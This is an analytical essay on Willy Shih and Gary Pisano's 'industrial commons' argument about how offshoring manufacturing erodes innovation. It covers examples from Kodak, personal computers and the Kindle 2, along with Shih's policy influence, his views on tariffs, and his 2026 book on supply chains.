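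A commons tends to stay in one place because much technical knowledge is hard to write down. Engineers pass it on in person or take it with them when they change jobs, and most people change jobs within the same area. Pisano and Shih cite research by another Harvard colleague, Lee Fleming, which found that distance strongly affects how knowledge passes between inventors. They also give the example of Novartis, a Swiss drug company that moved its research headquarters from Basel to Cambridge, Massachusetts, to be near the universities and biotech firms there.

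Shih traces the idea to his time at Kodak. When he arrived in 1997, engineers in Rochester were trying to build digital cameras on a highly automated assembly line. But he told Harvard Magazine that nobody in the United States had the expertise to make the small screens, the zoom lenses, the tiny motors that drove them or even the shutter buttons. Kodak had stopped making most kinds of camera decades earlier because all the money was in film, and American television makers had moved their assembly to Asia in the same period. He ran into the problem again with OLED displays, which needed a very even layer of silicon on glass that no American company was set up to produce.

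He compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which villagers ruin a shared pasture by overgrazing it. The comparison is a little loose, since companies weaken an industrial commons by leaving it, but the incentives are similar. Each company gives up a skill that doesn't matter to it at the time, and much of the harm falls on other companies later.

Shih had learned a different habit at IBM. He said engineers in the 1980s constantly heard that product development should be close to production, and when he worked for IBM in Austin, the factory was across the road. Cheap labour in China gave companies a reason to separate the two. By his figures, a worker in Rochester in the late 1990s cost Kodak more than 100 times as much as one in China.

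### From circuit boards to the Kindle

The personal computer is Pisano and Shih's most detailed example of how a commons erodes. In the late 1980s, American computer makers began paying contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble printed circuit boards. The contractors were cheaper because they paid low wages and served many customers. The risk seemed small, since the American companies kept the designs and gave the contractors detailed instructions.

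But assembling boards earned the contractors very little, so they looked for better-paid work. They persuaded their customers to let them assemble more of each computer, and then all of it. Many of the parts already came from Asia, so the contractors took over buying them as well. Next they did the detailed engineering from their customers' general designs, and eventually they took over the design too. By 2009 they were designing and making nearly every Windows notebook.

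Pisano and Shih think the same thing can happen wherever new products depend on new ways of making them. Process engineers, who work out how to make things, need daily contact with a factory to keep their skills. Without those skills, a company struggles to develop new manufacturing methods, and then it can't develop products that need them. When a company saves money by moving production abroad, its rivals usually do the same, so the damage spreads. Experienced people leave the region, students choose other subjects, and suppliers follow their customers abroad.

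The loss can also affect industries that had no part in the original decision. General Motors had to get the battery for its first Chevrolet Volt from South Korea because battery makers had followed consumer electronics to Asia. Many earlier losses can also affect a single product. Amazon designed its 2009 e-reader, the Kindle 2, in California, but the main parts came from Asia.

| Part | Made in | Pisano and Shih's explanation |
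|---|---|---|
| Screen | Taiwan | It needs skills from making flat-panel displays, which had moved to Asia |
| Battery | China | Battery makers had followed electronics and notebook computers |
| Controller board | China | American companies had long since outsourced circuit boards |
| Flexible-circuit connector | China | Suppliers had followed electronics and computers |
| Polished plastic case | China | Suppliers had followed toys, electronics and computers |
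| Wireless card | South Korea | The country had built up its own mobile phone industry |

Pisano and Shih say the Kindle 2 "can't" be made in the United States, which is probably too strong for some of these parts. Amazon could presumably have found or paid for an American circuit-board factory if it had been willing to charge much more. The screen is a better example. Its electronic ink originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and E Ink, a company in Cambridge, turned it into a product but still had to go to Asia to make the complete screen.

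### When can production safely move?

Pisano and Shih don't think companies should keep all their factories at home. In *Does America Really Need Manufacturing?* (Pisano and Shih, 2012), also in Harvard Business Review, they propose a test based on two properties of an industry. One is modularity, or how independently designers and factories can work. The other is the maturity of the manufacturing process, which depends on how much room it still has to improve rather than on its age. When DuPont's scientists discovered Kevlar, the fibre in body armour, the process for making it was very immature, and the company spent 15 years and $500 million learning to manufacture and weave it.

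Combining the two gives four outcomes:

| | Mature process | Process still improving quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Design and production separate easily** | *Pure product innovation*, as in many chips. Outsourcing makes sense. | *Pure process innovation*, as in dense flexible circuits. Outsourcing can work, but a company may give up a valuable source of improvement. |
| **Design depends closely on production** | *Process-embedded innovation*, as in high fashion. Designers and factories should stay close. | *Process-driven innovation*, as in biotech drugs. Separation is very risky. |

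Chip design is easy to separate from manufacturing because designers can follow a factory's design rules, a list of what it can reliably make. This allows Qualcomm to design chips without owning a factory, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make chips for other firms. The flexible circuits that connect parts inside an iPad also have design rules. But they contain thousands of microscopic holes and wires, so manufacturers can still gain a lot by finding better ways to make them.

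In high fashion, the way someone cuts a fabric or sews a seam can change how a garment hangs. One luxury clothing company that Pisano and Shih studied used only local fabric suppliers, because its designers and the suppliers' engineers needed to talk almost constantly. Biotech drugs are even harder to make, because their molecules are too complex for ordinary chemical synthesis. Companies had to develop new processes, such as growing mammalian cells, before they could sell the drugs.

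Pisano and Shih describe a biotech company that outsourced production to the other side of the world after looking only at capital costs and financial returns. It hardly consulted the scientists who had developed the process. The contractor was experienced but had trouble making larger quantities. Shortages hurt the biotech company's share price, and another company eventually bought it.

An industry can also change category. For decades, Boeing had outsourced large sections of its aircraft and assembled them in Washington State. When it replaced aluminium with carbon-fibre composites in the 787 Dreamliner, the old design rules no longer fully predicted how stress would travel through the whole aircraft. Some sections didn't fit together properly, and the redesign caused long delays.

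The test is useful for a manager, but it doesn't fit well with the argument about the commons. In 2009 Pisano and Shih listed chips from "fabless" companies (those without factories) among the products America could no longer make. They also blamed the move of chip factories to Asia for much of the country's weakness in solar panels. Three years later, fabless chips were their main example of outsourcing that "makes a lot of sense". Both can be true, because the test is about what is good for one company and the commons argument is about what everyone loses. Outsourcing circuit boards in the 1980s would probably have passed the test too.

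### Is manufacturing special?

The standard objection is that manufacturing deserves no more help than any other business. MIT Technology Review's *Why Manufacturing Matters* (2011) quotes a budget director under the first President Bush: "Potato chips or silicon chips—who cares? They are both chips." On this view, if another country can make something more cheaply, Americans should buy it and put their money and workers to better use. Pisano and Shih accept part of this, saying that if the United States had never let old industries go, it would still be largely agricultural and probably quite poor. But they object that the price of a circuit board doesn't include the value of future industries that might need the same skills.

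A newer objection, which is harder to answer, is that a country can send its factories abroad without harming innovation. According to MIT Technology Review, digital tools and modular products have let companies separate design from production in industries that used to combine them. Many of those companies have been very successful, so the objection is at least plausible.

In 2009, Pisano and Shih called Apple the "standout exception" among American computer makers because it had kept a first-rate design operation at home while outsourcing production, but they wondered how long it could continue. Apple still designs its products in California. Shih said in 2012 that Apple made this work through frequent flights to China, where its product staff spent a lot of time solving problems near the factories. That suggests designing products far from the factories is expensive, but a rich company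 can afford it.

Most of the evidence in the two articles comes from histories of industries where production and innovation both left. These histories show how one loss can lead to another, but not how often it does. Fleming's research supports the claim that knowledge is hard to pass on over long distances, which is only one step in the argument. Pisano and Shih also point out that America's high-technology trade went from a surplus of $27.8 billion in 2000 to a deficit of $53.6 billion in 2007. But trade figures record where companies make goods, not where they invent them, so an iPhone designed in California counts as an import.

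A better test would compare the number of new products or patents from similar companies, some of which had moved production abroad. Neither article makes that comparison. Pisano and Shih are persuasive about particular technologies, such as batteries and displays, but without that comparison they have much less support for the broader claim that an economy without advanced manufacturing "will lose its ability to innovate".

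### Influence in Washington

Pisano and Shih give the government more cautious advice than their diagnosis might suggest. They oppose "picking winners", or giving public money to chosen companies. In 2009 they argued against more aid for General Motors, partly because the healthy American factories of Toyota, Honda and other foreign companies also supported the commons. In 2012 they wrote that no amount of government aid would let American solar panel makers catch up, because the electronics suppliers they needed were in Asia.

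Pisano and Shih wanted the government to pay for research and training instead. They supported a proposal from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. It called for $500 million a year, rising to $1 billion, for research in fields such as robotics and new materials. They thought it was unlikely to pass, though the amount was small compared with the federal research budget of $143 billion.

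In 2017 Shih told Wang that the 2009 article and the book had "a significant influence" on the National Network for Manufacturing Innovation, a federal programme of research institutes that the Obama administration launched in 2012. He said the article had led to regular conversations with the National Economic Council, which advises the president, and that he understood Obama had read it. These claims are plausible but rest on his own account. The article is more likely than the book to have influenced the programme, because it had been out for three years by the launch, while the book came out that same year, after the president's advisers had made their research proposal.

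Shih made a more modest claim about semiconductors. He told Wang that he had pressed for a close review of the American chip industry's future and that the president's advisers had just published recommendations on the subject, but he didn't say that they had acted because of him.

His later work on chips is much better documented. The U.S. Department of Commerce named him one of the first 24 members of the Industrial Advisory Committee for CHIPS for America, the federal programme to strengthen the country's chip industry. The first appointments date from September 2022, according to NIST's *CHIPS for America Welcomes New and Returning Members to the Industrial Advisory Committee* (2024). NIST, the standards agency within the department, announced his second term in October 2024 and mistakenly listed him as an economist. Members serve three-year terms, so his would normally last until autumn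 2027.

The committee advises on research, and the department said it would take no part in choosing which companies received money, so Shih had no formal say in which chip plants the government funded. The role fits his long-standing view that public money should go to research that many companies can use. In an essay for American Compass, a conservative policy group, he called for consortia in which competitors share early research. He also wanted to rebuild manufacturing in critical areas, after the Covid-19 pandemic had shown how little medical equipment the country could make.

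The book was also read in China, where its account of how America lost its industrial commons could serve as advice on how to build one. When Shih visited in January 2017, he met many officials and business people who had read the Chinese translation. The chairman of one company named about half a dozen cities where he had discussed the book with local leaders.

### Tariffs, China and the cost of coming back

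Moving a factory from an expensive country to a cheap one is fairly easy, because the savings pay for the move. For a move back, "there's nothing that's going to pay for that", Shih said in *To Get Smarter About Your Supply Chain, Start With First Principles*, a Chief Executive interview from about 2022. He thinks an American factory can still compete if it is more productive, has a cheaper way of making the product, or makes something so advanced that the cost of wages hardly matters. He had visited American factories where labour cost $130 an hour, which was not a problem because the products were so valuable.

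He drew partly on his work as a company director. Chief Executive introduced him as a current board member of Flex, formerly Flextronics, so his tie to contract manufacturing lasted about a decade longer than the commission's biographies show. Shih said that a company whose board he sat on had operations in China, where migrant workers lived in dormitories at the factory. So when a Chinese city went into lockdown, he knew at once that workers who had gone home could not return.

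He has long doubted that tariffs can solve the problem. In 2017 he told Wang that creating manufacturing jobs was much more complicated than imposing tariffs or pressing companies to move back. At a Port of Los Angeles online briefing in October 2026, he again questioned whether tariffs alone could bring back manufacturing on a large scale, according to China Daily's *Expert: Global supply chains remain interconnected despite trade tensions* (2026). He said American companies remained competitive in advanced industries that depend on specialised knowledge, but would struggle to make many labour-intensive consumer goods at home.

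Shih also thinks moving assembly out of China often changes less than it seems to. Under the "China Plus One" strategy, companies keep some production in China and add a second country, such as Vietnam or Mexico. China's direct share of American imports has fallen a lot since 2017, but the new assembly plants still buy many parts from Chinese suppliers. As evidence, he pointed to new shipping routes from Shanghai and Ningbo to Mexico's Pacific coast. He said moving the suppliers to Mexico as well would take a decade. In the earlier interview he had been very positive about manufacturing in Mexico, and he may still be, since a good location can take a long time to develop.

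Shih expects companies to keep their options open until trade policy settles, even after the recent summit and extended truce between China and the United States. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, which has an interest in reporting that Chinese suppliers are hard to replace. But the newspaper quotes Shih directly on the main points, and those points agree with what he has told American publications.

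### The new book

Shih's latest book uses everyday products to explain global supply chains to ordinary readers. Wiley published it on 3 November 2026, according to a bookseller's listing, which gives the title as *Where Does Your Stuff Come From* (Shih, 2026). The description on the same page calls it *Where Does My Stuff Come From?*, as China Daily did three weeks before publication, so "My" is more likely to be right, but only the printed title page can confirm this. The subtitle also differs between the bookseller (*The Logic Behind Global Supply Chains in a Changing World*) and China Daily (*The Strange Economic Power of Global Supply Chains*).

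Shih argues in the book that products come from particular places for economic reasons most buyers never see. The name on a label often doesn't identify the manufacturer, and cashews from "Vietnam" may have grown in West Africa. Governments can use tariffs and industrial policy to change where companies make things, but Americans can't easily have more domestic factories, high wages and a wide choice of cheap goods all at once. Shih told the October briefing that he got the idea from talking to students, many of whom seemed to think products simply came from Amazon.

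Shih's emphasis has changed a good deal since 2009. He and Pisano then presented the Kindle's Asian parts as a warning, but he now says that Americans should "not be afraid to import components" from people who make them better. The 2012 test explains some of the difference, since it allowed companies to buy mature, standard products abroad, but not all of it, because the components he and Pisano warned about included batteries and displays.
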